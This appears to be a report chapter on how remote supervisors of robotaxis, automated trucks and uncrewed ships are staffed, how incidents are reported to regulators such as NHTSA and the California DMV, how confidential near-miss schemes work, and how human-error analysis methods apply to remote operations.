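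For ships, the minimum number of people must be enough for normal operation and emergencies, and the International Maritime Organization wants it to allow for fatigue and adequate rest. There must be enough qualified operators to cover every watch, and companies should design the duties "to maintain operational attentiveness". That phrase is unusual in a manning rule because it is also a reason not to give people too little to do.

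The Code sets no hours of rest itself but refers to STCW, which requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days. This permits a 91-hour working week. Seafarers live where they work, but an operator ashore may spend two of those ten hours travelling. A government that applies the STCW minimums to remote operations centres should probably raise them.

California applies truckers' limits on driving hours to remote drivers of heavy vehicles. For trips between states, they may drive no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after ten hours off. Employers set the hours of remote assistants, even those who advise the same trucks. Tesla's operators work about seven and a half hours at the screen, for at most five days in a row.

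Aurora's 12-hour shifts would easily satisfy the STCW rest rule, but research on shift work gives reason for caution. In *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (2003), Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker combined industrial accident and injury figures and found that the risk was over a quarter higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones, and about a third higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first. Factory injury figures are an imperfect guide to errors at a screen, but they are still the best reason to limit consecutive nights first, since a company can do that without hiring anyone.

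Waymo lets its assistants log out whenever they are tired, and the software passes their work to others. In the invented fleet, if one of the six assistants logs out, the mean delay rises from 11 to 45 seconds. Assistants who can see the queue on their screens may well keep working when tired, so a roster needs at least one spare person for them to be really free to stop.

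## Which incidents must companies report to the authorities?

The public knows about the wrong answer in Austin because federal investigators chose to examine the case. Regulators learn about most other incidents from reports that companies must file by law. A report is useful for judging supervision only if it shows whether a remote person's answer, or a delay in giving it, contributed to the incident, and few current forms were designed to record that.

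### The federal crash-reporting order

In the United States, the main reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It applies only to the companies it names, which are vehicle manufacturers, developers of driving systems and operators of automated fleets. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. This includes crashes in which a safety driver took the wheel just before impact, as in Tempe.

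| Deadline | Crashes involving a vehicle with an automated driving system |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital; a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; an air bag deploys; a vehicle needs towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with expected damage above $1,000; crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something |
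| 15th of the month after new information arrives | Updates to five-day reports |

The time limit for reporting starts with an allegation of an incident, even an unverified one in a news story or a customer's complaint. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

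Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user. They had five days to report other crashes in which an air bag deployed or a vehicle needed towing, and that deadline still applies. They also had to report all remaining crashes of automated vehicles monthly, however small, and file a report even in months without one. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. The agency adds that most companies contact it directly after a serious crash anyway. Five days is probably soon enough for most investigations, but informal contact is a weak substitute for a written report, as the Cruise case below shows.

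The damage threshold mainly excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. Some of these could be relevant to supervision. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane to wait for an assistant and another car bumps it, causing $900 of damage, the company need not report the crash unless it meets one of the five-day criteria. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the new exclusions and the lack of serious action on underreporting.

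In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep its crash-reporting order unchanged. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year, roughly half of them serious enough for a five-day report. Some commenters wanted companies to report near misses and miles driven as well. NHTSA refused because of the extra work, and because it uses the order to find defects rather than to compare companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes other federal work on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

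NHTSA publishes the reports every month as data files. Companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating limits, and all or part of the written narrative. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps this information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request. The agency also warns against comparing companies by crash counts, because it doesn't collect fleet sizes or mileage under the order.

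### What the federal form records about remote staff

In the form's field for the vehicle's driver or operator, a company enters "Remote" when someone outside the vehicle "is capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance", according to the definitions in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). The entry can be the same whether a remote assistant's instructions led to the crash, the assistant was still reading the car's request for help, or the assistant had nothing to do with the crash.

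Companies must put any other details in the narrative. The instructions in the original 2021 version of NHTSA's *Incident Report Form* call for details from before, during and after the crash, including which automated features were on, but not whether the vehicle had requested help. A company that mentions an assistant's answer in the narrative can ask the agency to withhold that passage.

The company also has no duty to gather more information, so it could file an accurate report without checking what its assistant had answered. It must update a five-day report when it receives materially new information, but the order does not require updates to monthly reports.

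The company did not have to file a federal crash report on the Austin incident, because the car passed the school bus without hitting anything. The order excludes near misses, so it leaves out many cases in which an assistant's mistake does no damage only because nobody was in the way.

Four extra fields would solve most of this for crashes: whether the vehicle had sent a request for help in the few minutes before the crash, what the request was, what answer the vehicle received and when, and whether it acted on the answer. Companies such as Waymo already route every request through software, so filling in these fields should take little work. The planned regulation would be a good opportunity to add them.

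### California's new reports

California's 2026 testing rules require five kinds of report. The California DMV began requiring the monthly reports on system failures, immobilisations and mileage 120 days after the rules took effect, around the end of August.

| Report | Who files it | What it covers | What it records about remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | All companies testing | The same crashes as the federal order, on the same deadlines | Operator type and narrative only |
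| System failures | Companies testing with safety drivers | Each time the driver takes over because of a failure | Loss of communication, as a possible cause |
| Hard braking | All companies testing | Time, place, object, distance, closing speed and braking rate | Nothing |
| Immobilisations | Companies testing without drivers | Vehicles stuck in a traffic lane | Whether remote assistance tried to move the vehicle, and whether it succeeded |
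| Miles driven | All companies testing | Each vehicle's miles in autonomous mode | Nothing |

For collisions, companies must send California the full content of their federal report. This matters because federal law bars NHTSA from giving state governments the passages it keeps confidential. The federal order's June 2025 requirements will still apply in California if a future administration cancels the order. But California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025) has the same weakness as the federal form, because it copies the federal field for operator type and adds none for a remote person's answer.

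The department can ask for more information after a crash, including video and the commands that the automated driving system issued. Each car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. Thirty seconds may be too short to capture an answer that an assistant gave a minute earlier. The rule also sets no minimum for how long the car must keep recording after the impact, when it may still be moving.

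The report on hard braking is the most technical. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) includes the distance to the object and how fast the vehicle was approaching it, from which an analyst can estimate how hard it needed to brake. If the object keeps a constant speed, the minimum braking needed to avoid it is

closing speed² ÷ (2 × distance).

A car travelling at 10 metres per second can stop within 20 metres by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, it may have braked harder than necessary or predicted that the object would move into its path. Hard braking is sometimes correct, such as when a child runs into the road, so these figures are most useful for finding events to examine more closely.

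The immobilisation report comes closest to recording remote supervision. It includes how long the vehicle stood still, whether the ADS or remote assistance tried to move it before someone intervened manually, and how it left the lane, with a remote assistant's command as one possible entry. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* also has codes for blocking emergency vehicles, stopping on rail tracks and several vehicles getting stuck together. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, supported these additions because they seemed designed to measure the effect on emergency crews, railways and other road users.

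Even this report would not show why the car was stuck. After an event like the San Francisco power cut, it could show that remote assistance had tried to move a car, but not that the car had waited six minutes for an answer. The duration field measures the time until a person at the scene or a remote driver moves the vehicle. This works for cars that need rescuing, but most of Waymo's cars in the power cut eventually drove on by themselves.

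Incidents without a crash can also reach the state through the police. When an officer issues a notice that an autonomous vehicle broke a traffic law, the company has to forward it to the state within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026) warns that companies that fail to do so may lose their permits. A car that illegally passed a school bus on an assistant's advice would appear in these records only if an officer learned of the violation and issued a notice.

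### Why disengagement reports ended

The report on system failures replaces the annual disengagement report, for which California's testing programme was best known. For about ten years, companies had to report how often their test cars left autonomous mode. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. For 2018, Waymo reported about 11,000 miles per disengagement and Apple about one.

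Companies counted takeovers differently, so their figures don't show that Waymo's cars were 10,000 times safer. Apple told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and it counted far more events. Other companies replayed takeovers in a simulator and left out those the car would have handled by itself. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty roads. Although his company had an interest in the argument, Kyle Vogt, then a senior executive at Cruise, was right to argue in "The Disengagement Myth" (2020) that the numbers were a poor guide to whether a car was ready for service.

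For safety drivers, a worse defect was that the measure gave companies that cared about their ranking a reason to discourage caution. A driver who intervened early made the company look worse than one who waited to see whether the software would recover. The reports also became less relevant as companies removed the drivers, because a robotaxi stays in autonomous mode while a remote assistant advises it, and so has not disengaged.

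California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents system failures, immobilisations and hard braking as new safety metrics. Some of the changes clearly address the old problems. Companies must now report a system failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. They must also give the time and exact location, and describe the cause in language a non-technical person can follow. Monthly mileage makes it possible to calculate rates, although these still depend on how difficult the roads are.

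The new definition also has a gap. It covers takeovers in response to a "malfunction" that prevents the system from driving reliably, including when its performance is degraded. Suppose Uber's driver in Tempe had looked up in time and steered round the pedestrian. The sensors were working and the software was running as written, so a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. The old rule would have covered the takeover because safe operation required it. The list of possible causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the department would want such a case reported, but the department should say so explicitly.

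### What Cruise left out

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over without waiting for its remote centre to reply, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

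Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company told the press that the other driver had caused the accident and that the Cruise car had braked, but left out the dragging. On 3 October, employees met with city officials, the California DMV and NHTSA. They played or tried to play a video, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, due within a day under the order then in force, also omitted the dragging, as did the follow-up report ten days later.

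The California DMV said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, for safety reasons and for misrepresentation. Financial penalties followed in 2024.

| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 |
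| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight, September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

Losing the permits hurt Cruise more than the fines, which were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

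Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. Its report to their boards, published in January 2024, found that at least 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Senior managers had concentrated on correcting the impression that their car had caused the accident. The employees who met the regulators planned to let the video "speak for itself" and did not describe the dragging aloud, but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

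The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It also criticised Cruise for having no standard way of collecting the facts after an accident and passing them to regulators, and for making no one responsible for knowing all the facts and checking each report against them. The firm recommended giving one person that responsibility and creating a dedicated regulatory team.

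The review did not find that employees had intended to deceive the regulators. But ten months later, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission is stronger evidence about the written report, because a company has little reason to confess to a crime it did not commit. Companies do settle to end a case, though. The two findings may also concern different people. Employees who each thought someone else had explained the dragging could together produce a false report.

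Regulators eventually obtained a video that contradicted Cruise's account. A car's cameras don't record a remote assistant's wrong answer. The company's server logs would show it, but regulators have to know about those logs and ask for them, so the reporting process that failed at Cruise would be even less likely to reveal a mistake by remote staff. A company could reduce the risk of leaving such a mistake out of its report by having the person who signs it read the remote session's log first.

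### Casualties on ships with nobody on board

The International Maritime Organization's Casualty Investigation Code, mandatory since 2010, requires a ship's flag state to ensure an investigation of every "very serious" marine casualty, meaning the total loss of a ship, a death or severe environmental damage. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Less serious casualties include collisions, groundings and material damage to a ship. The definition of a marine casualty depends on the operation of a ship and does not require a crew, so it also covers the grounding of an unmanned cargo ship.

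National law determines who has to report. Under Britain's Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2012, the master must notify the Marine Accident Investigation Branch by the quickest means available. If the master has died, the duty passes to the senior surviving officer. The owner must also report unless satisfied that one of them has done so. These rules can work for an unmanned ship because the MASS Code requires it to have a human master, who may be ashore. If the company changes masters during a voyage, its log has to show who was in command at the time.

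American rules require companies to report some ship failures even if they cause no damage. The Coast Guard requires immediate notice, and a written report within five days, when a vessel becomes less manoeuvrable because it has lost propulsion, steering or a related control system. This would probably include a ship that could not be steered because its communications link had failed, but a robotaxi that lost its link and stopped safely would not need a federal crash report.

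The Casualty Investigation Code protects seafarers who give evidence, for example by giving them access to legal advice and requiring that they be told the purpose of the investigation. But it defines a seafarer as someone working on board a ship, which leaves out operators in remote operations centres. Operators who risk prosecution may be reluctant to admit that they misread a screen. A flag state could extend the same protections to remote operators in its own law.

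Voyage data recorders have a similar problem on unmanned ships, because their microphones are on the bridge and miss the conversation ashore that explains the accident. The international safety convention for ships requires these recorders on passenger ships on international voyages and on cargo ships of 3,000 gross tonnage or more. They store the ship's position, speed and heading, the radar picture, alarms, engine and rudder orders, and sound from the bridge.

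An investigator would therefore need a matching record from the centre, including what each screen displayed, the alerts and who acknowledged them, the operator's commands, and the delay on the link. The MASS Code already requires displays at both ends to show which location has control, and logging them would establish who was steering. The clocks on ship and shore must also agree, because a three-second difference could make it look as if an operator had acted before an alarm when the alarm came first. The Code is voluntary, so companies must keep these records only if the flag state requires it or if older laws on preserving evidence cover the centre.

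Authorities seem to have published few, if any, investigations of accidents involving uncrewed commercial vessels. The best-documented recent accidents happened in US Navy trials off California in 2025. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled during a test and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A source told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed. The international casualty rules do not cover naval vessels, so no public investigation has to follow. Commercial operators would learn a good deal from one, because a survey company could have an accident like the support boat's.

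### Britain's inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates statutory inspectors who will investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Like marine investigators, they will identify risks rather than establish blame or liability. They can demand information and enter premises, so they could examine a remote assistant's screen recordings as well as the car.

The Act also makes companies answerable to the regulator if they are responsible for how a vehicle drives itself or for overseeing journeys with nobody in charge on board. These companies commit an offence if they withhold safety-relevant information from the regulator or falsify it, and the offence is more serious if this causes death or serious injury. These offences cover what Cruise did more directly than the American order does. In that case, the US government relied on a general law against falsifying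 records. The British government intends to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Of the road regimes described here, Britain's is the most likely to reveal that a remote person's answer contributed to an incident, provided that an inspector investigates. The United States has a comparable body, the NTSB, whose preliminary report on the Austin incident made public the remote person's answer of "No". But neither the British inspectors nor the NTSB can investigate thousands of incidents a year, so both need routine reports to find the few that matter. If Britain's detailed reporting rules copy the American form, its inspectors will see many crashes marked "Remote" and be unable to tell which began with a wrong answer.

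## Do operators report their own errors and near misses?

Seafarers and professional drivers report some of their errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and leave many others unreported. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for safety drivers, remote assistants or remote ship operators. Operators' own reports matter because a company can tell the authorities only what it knows, and its mandatory reports mostly cover crashes and other visible failures. Those reports leave out events such as a remote assistant selecting a wrong answer and correcting it before sending, an operator confusing two ships because their displays look alike, or a safety driver nodding off on an empty road and waking in time.

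People can die when a near miss is not shared with others who might make the same mistake. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told their company, but no channel existed for warning other airlines.

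### How confidential reporting works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports, presumably because it also punishes pilots. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began collecting the reports instead in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023 from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, including drone crews, whose work is the most similar to a remote operator's.

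NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. The reporter sends it online or by post, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation able to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and select some for fuller analysis. They may phone the reporter with questions.
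4. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, remove all identifying data and destroy the original.
5. The analysed reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts as lessons.

The FAA will not fine a reporter or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if the violation was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days and they had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence, and it does not bind employers.

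NASA cannot order changes, but its alerts sometimes lead to them. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that the markings met the standards but could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. A remote assistant's complaint about a confusing screen might well concern the same kind of problem, a design that complies with the rules but misleads people.

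CHIRP, a British charity, has run a similar scheme for seafarers since 2003. Its *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles 2025-26* (2026) records 330 reports in 2025. CHIRP rejects anonymous reports because it cannot check them. Its staff investigate each valid report. According to Fields, in *Safety first and last*, they ask for the reporter's consent before approaching the company or anyone else. They then delete the reporter's details, which disappear from the backups within 63 days. A board of maritime experts discusses the cases without names or places, and CHIRP publishes a selection of them in its newsletters.

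CHIRP is a charity and cannot waive penalties, so it protects reporters mainly by keeping their identities secret. Unlike NASA, it also argues the reporter's case with the company and, if necessary, with the ship's flag state. The Seafarers' Charity's *CHIRP speaking up for safety at sea* says companies then act in about 85 percent of cases, but that charity helps fund CHIRP and the figure has not been independently checked.

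IIMS's *CHIRP maritime annual digest 2024 published* (2025) says that CHIRP received its first report about an autonomous ship in 2024. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes a later case, in which an uncrewed vessel and its support boat left a fuelling jetty and could not manoeuvre safely among yachts entering the harbour. In CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, a crewed boat heading into the sun's glare near a wind farm hit and sank an uncrewed vessel. The lessons in these two reports concern port traffic and the crewed boat's lookout. Neither report covers what the remote operator saw or whether an alert sounded, so they are little help to someone designing a remote operations centre.

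Confidentiality is also harder to provide in such a small field. A pilot's report is one of 100,000 a year, but if a newsletter described a robotaxi that passed a school bus on an assistant's advice, the company would recognise the event and could identify the assistant from its logs. A scheme for remote supervisors would therefore need employers to promise not to try to identify the reporter.

### How much goes unreported

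For *Near-miss Reporting as Seen from Seafarers' Perspective* (2021), Hasanspahić, Frančić and colleagues surveyed 223 seafarers online. Although 95.5 percent thought people should report near misses, only 38.5 percent reported every one they saw. This may be partly because only 22 percent could acceptably define a near miss. Few feared the consequences of reporting. About 9 percent expected to be blamed, and 12 percent worried about getting someone into trouble. But just over half of the respondents were senior officers, who probably have less to fear than a deckhand.

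People are more afraid when an official investigation is under way. In a Seafarers' Rights International survey based on 3,480 questionnaires, reported by Seatrade Maritime, nearly half of respondents said they would be reluctant to cooperate fully with accident investigators. Their reasons included the risk of being implicated in a crime, distrust of the authorities and worry about their jobs.

The kinds of events people leave out may matter more than the number. *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) cites estimates that 59 to 70 percent of events in shipping go unreported. It also cites earlier studies in which seafarers reported technical faults and errors they had corrected, but not events that could look like professional failures. If remote supervisors behave the same way, a company will receive far more reports of blurred cameras than of supervisors misreading clear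 images.

People also avoid reporting fatigue. In a 2019 Loughborough University survey of about 1,350 London bus drivers, 36 percent had had a close call because of fatigue in the previous 12 months and 5 percent had had an accident, according to SHP Online. An employer that counted only accidents would miss most of these warnings. *Bus driver fatigue* describes focus groups with 65 London drivers, who were uncomfortable reporting fatigue for fear of discipline, and interviews with 11 managers, who said they would encourage such reports. Unite's *London bus driver fatigue putting drivers and public at risk* describes a 2026 poll in which 83 percent feared discipline, lost earnings or lost rest-day work. The union has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the focus groups. It also suggests that a promise not to retaliate, such as Aurora's to its remote assistants,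 may not be enough if people lose pay when they stop work.

Some companies try to get more reports by setting quotas. Bhattacharya studied a shipping company with more than 50 vessels that required two or three near-miss reports per ship each month, or 24 to 36 a year. Its ships sent an average of 28 to 32 a year, about as many as the company required. The company also had a quota for hazard reports. These rose from 222 per ship in 2015 to 518 in 2016 and 971 in 2017, when the company raised that quota and offered money to the ship with the most reports. Bhattacharya concluded that the extra reports had not led to fewer near misses or incidents. Incidents per ship did fall over the period, from 5.6 to 3.6 a year, so something else may have improved. In the survey by Hasanspahić and colleagues, one seafarer estimated that crews invented 80 percent of near-miss reports to fill quotas.

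For studying whether supervisors of autonomous vehicles report their own errors, the best starting point is probably the record of safety drivers' interventions at Vay, because it captured remote drivers' errors whether or not the remote drivers would have admitted them. If a company also asked its trainees to list their own errors after each drive, it could compare their lists with the intervention record to measure how much the trainees left out.

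### Just culture and its limits

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that people report errors only in a "just culture", where the employer punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, and everyone knows where the line between them is. An employer can draw that line with the substitution test, by asking whether someone with similar training would have made the same error in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will not prevent the error from happening again.

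Remote supervision makes this test unusually easy to apply. Waymo could show the images from the Austin school bus incident to 20 other assistants and ask them the same question. If several also answered "No", the fault would lie mainly in the pictures or the question. The test is less helpful when rule-breaking is common. Streaming a television show at the wheel was clearly reckless, but Uber had already caught other drivers breaking its phone rule, so punishing the Tempe driver would not have fixed the wider problem.

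Critics object that a just culture can shield people who are bad at the job. An assistant who reported every wrong answer could, in theory, go on giving them for years. The FAA's conditions partly meet this objection by excluding deliberate acts, incompetence and repeat violations. But confidentiality still has a drawback, because once NASA has destroyed the original reports, nobody can see that ten similar ones came from the same person. A company can reduce this problem by assessing competence separately, through skill tests and random reviews of recorded work, so that it doesn't need self-reports to identify a weak performer.

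A promise not to blame people can also have too many exceptions. Hasanspahić and colleagues describe shipping companies that promise not to blame people for near misses unless negligence caused them. Almost any lapse can look negligent afterwards, so a cautious seafarer would not rely on that promise. Sidney Dekker's *Just Culture* (2007) argues that who draws the line between acceptable and blameworthy conduct matters more than where it is drawn. American airlines address this through company-level programmes run jointly by the airline, the FAA and usually a union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators. A robotaxi company could copy the arrangement by giving experienced assistants a seat on the panel that reviews reports.

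### Debriefs and recorded data

Within a company, the simplest way to report errors and near misses is a conversation at the end of a shift, such as the debrief AVSC recommends for test crews. AVSC also wants companies to encourage safety drivers to share their concerns openly and to have a separate team review unfamiliar events. A debrief suits a safety driver who intervenes a few times a day. A remote assistant may answer far more requests in a shift than anyone can remember, so a button to flag confusing requests immediately would probably work better.

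Software can also search the recordings for events such as hard braking, late takeovers or answers that contradict the sensor data. This doesn't require anyone to remember an event or have the courage to report it, but the software finds only the types of events its designers specified.

| Event | What a self-report misses | What automatic recording misses |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor almost sends a wrong answer | Cases the person forgets or hides | The whole event, unless the system saves changes made before sending |
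| A wrong answer causes no harm | Errors the supervisor never notices | The error, unless someone checks the answer against the video |
| A display is confusing | Confusion the supervisor has grown used to | The reason for a slow or wrong response |
| A supervisor is tired | Fatigue the person is afraid to admit | Poor sleep before the shift |
| The supervisor and the software both overlook a hazard | The whole event | The whole event, unless someone later reanalyses the recording |

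Comparing crews' own records with automatic recordings can expose problems that neither would reveal alone. CHIRP's digest describes a shipping company that checked its crews' paperwork against their ships' voyage data recorders. A checklist stated that officers had verified the ship's position by taking bearings, but the recorder held no evidence of it. The company found similar discrepancies across its fleet. However, the playback lacked the rudder angle and water depth, so missing evidence did not always prove that an officer had skipped a task.

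Airlines also use flight recordings to start conversations with pilots. When software flags an unusual landing, for example, many airlines allow only a designated colleague, often from the pilots' union, to find out who was flying and ask what happened. This approach would suit remote assistants well, because only the assistant can explain why the log shows a 40-second delay in answering, for example that a passenger's call had covered half the screen.

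### From a report to a change

A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking whether the remedy worked. The International Safety Management Code already requires shipping companies to have one and to report and investigate accidents and near misses. The International Maritime Organization's MASS Code extends these systems to remote operations. Under it, companies should check that their procedures for remote and autonomous functions work, and consider the emotional pressure and particular stresses on the people involved. California also calls for safety management systems.

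The MASS Code lets a separate company run a remote operations centre under its own safety management system, which supplements the shipowner's. An operator's report about a misleading alert would go to the centre's management, but only the owner might be able to change the ship's software. The contract between them should therefore state who must answer such a report and by when. Logs must allow someone to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, but the minimum storage period is 30 days, so the evidence may be gone if an operator reports a near miss six weeks later.

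Operators can also raise problems before a design is final. Under the Code, they should help validate a system in realistic situations before it is certified, when a confusing display is still fairly cheap to change.

Reporting a danger doesn't help if managers overrule the people who report it. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes* describes a marine team that raised concerns about worsening weather. Commercial pressure kept the mission going beyond the vessel's planned limits, and the vessel capsized in a busy area on its way home. CHIRP suggests that decision-makers may have accepted more risk because nobody was on board. The team had warned the right company in time but lacked the authority to end the mission.

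Uber also received a warning five days before the Tempe crash, when Robbie Miller, an operations manager in its self-driving unit, emailed executives that the test cars were regularly having accidents and that some of the drivers lacked proper vetting or training. The news site The Information published the email in December 2018. Miller also proposed a large cut in the number of cars on the road. Nobody can know whether five days would have been enough to prevent the crash, but a safety management system should require the kind of cut Miller proposed, or a full suspension of testing, while someone outside the test programme looks into a serious warning.

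## Which analysis methods find weak points in a supervision design?

Incident reports reveal a weakness only after it has caused trouble. Human factors specialists can also look for weaknesses before the centre exists, using drawings, procedures and interviews. This costs far less than an experiment with operators. The main drawback is that the results depend heavily on what the analyst thinks to include.

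### Breaking the job into steps

Many of these methods start from a hierarchical task analysis, a technique that the British psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan introduced in the 1960s. The analyst reads manuals, watches people work or interviews those who will do the job, and writes down its overall goal. The analyst then divides this goal into smaller ones until each is simple enough to examine separately. For a remote assistant who has to tell a car whether a school bus has its signals on, the result might be:

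1. Open the request.
2. Examine the scene.
   - Find the vehicle in the camera view.
   - Decide whether it is a school bus.
   - Check its lights and stop arms.
3. Choose an answer and send it.

Each level has a plan. Here, the assistant would follow the steps in order but ask for more video if the signals were unclear. Writing the plan can already expose a fault, such as a station with no button for requesting more video.

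Jung and colleagues built more detailed task models for their European study of remote operations centres (ROCs). For each process, such as navigation or an emergency, the models list the operators' tasks and the information, equipment and other people they need. The researchers also used the models to work out how many people the centre would need. For road vehicles, *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) uses published literature and interviews to derive a remote operator's duties from those of safety drivers and the test assistants who ride with them.

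Both studies started from existing jobs. This is sensible, but it can easily leave out tasks that nobody on board has to do, such as noticing that a picture is several seconds old.

### Predicting errors and their probabilities

An analyst using SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, lists how each of the smallest steps in a task analysis could go wrong. David Embrey published the method in 1986. The analyst classifies each step as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection, and each class has its own short list of errors. A person can omit a check, for example, or make it at the wrong time or on the wrong object. For every credible error, the analyst records its consequence, likelihood and seriousness, whether a later step could catch it, and a remedy.

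In the school bus example, a check at the wrong time could mean looking at a still image taken between two flashes, and no later step would catch the error. A check on the wrong object could mean looking at the brake lights of a car in front of the bus. The station could prevent that by outlining the bus.

SHERPA suits short tasks whose steps follow a fixed order. It is much less likely to reveal problems that arise between people or across a fleet. For example, during the San Francisco power cut, every Waymo assistant could have carried out every step correctly while the queue of cars grew.

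Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error. The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for American nuclear plants. The analyst looks up a base probability for each error, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the probabilities, allowing for the chance that someone corrects an error.

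For a written list of more than ten items, the handbook gives a probability of 0.003 for skipping an item if the operator ticks off each one, and 0.01 if not. The British training checklist for total loss of control of a vessel has 23 entries. If omissions are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

with ticking: 1 − (1 − 0.003)²³ ≈ 7%

without ticking: 1 − (1 − 0.01)²³ ≈ 21%

The comparison is more useful than either probability alone, because it suggests that tick boxes are worth having even if both are wrong by the same factor.

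THERP also includes a correction for people who tend to make the same mistake. If each person errs with probability *p*, the chance that the second errs when the first has erred is (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 for moderate dependence and (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 for high dependence. Two remote assistants who are each wrong once in 100 requests would both be wrong once in 10,000 requests if they worked independently, about once in 660 with moderate dependence, and about once in 200 with high dependence. A company that relies on a second opinion therefore needs to know how independent the two assistants' judgments are.

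*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, cites two studies that applied human reliability analysis to autonomous ships. One combined THERP with a probabilistic network. The other used the Success Likelihood Index Method, in which experts rate the conditions of a task and the analyst converts their ratings into probabilities. The conversion requires at least two comparable tasks with known error rates, which new ROCs are unlikely to have.

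### Mapping the work and reviewing the room

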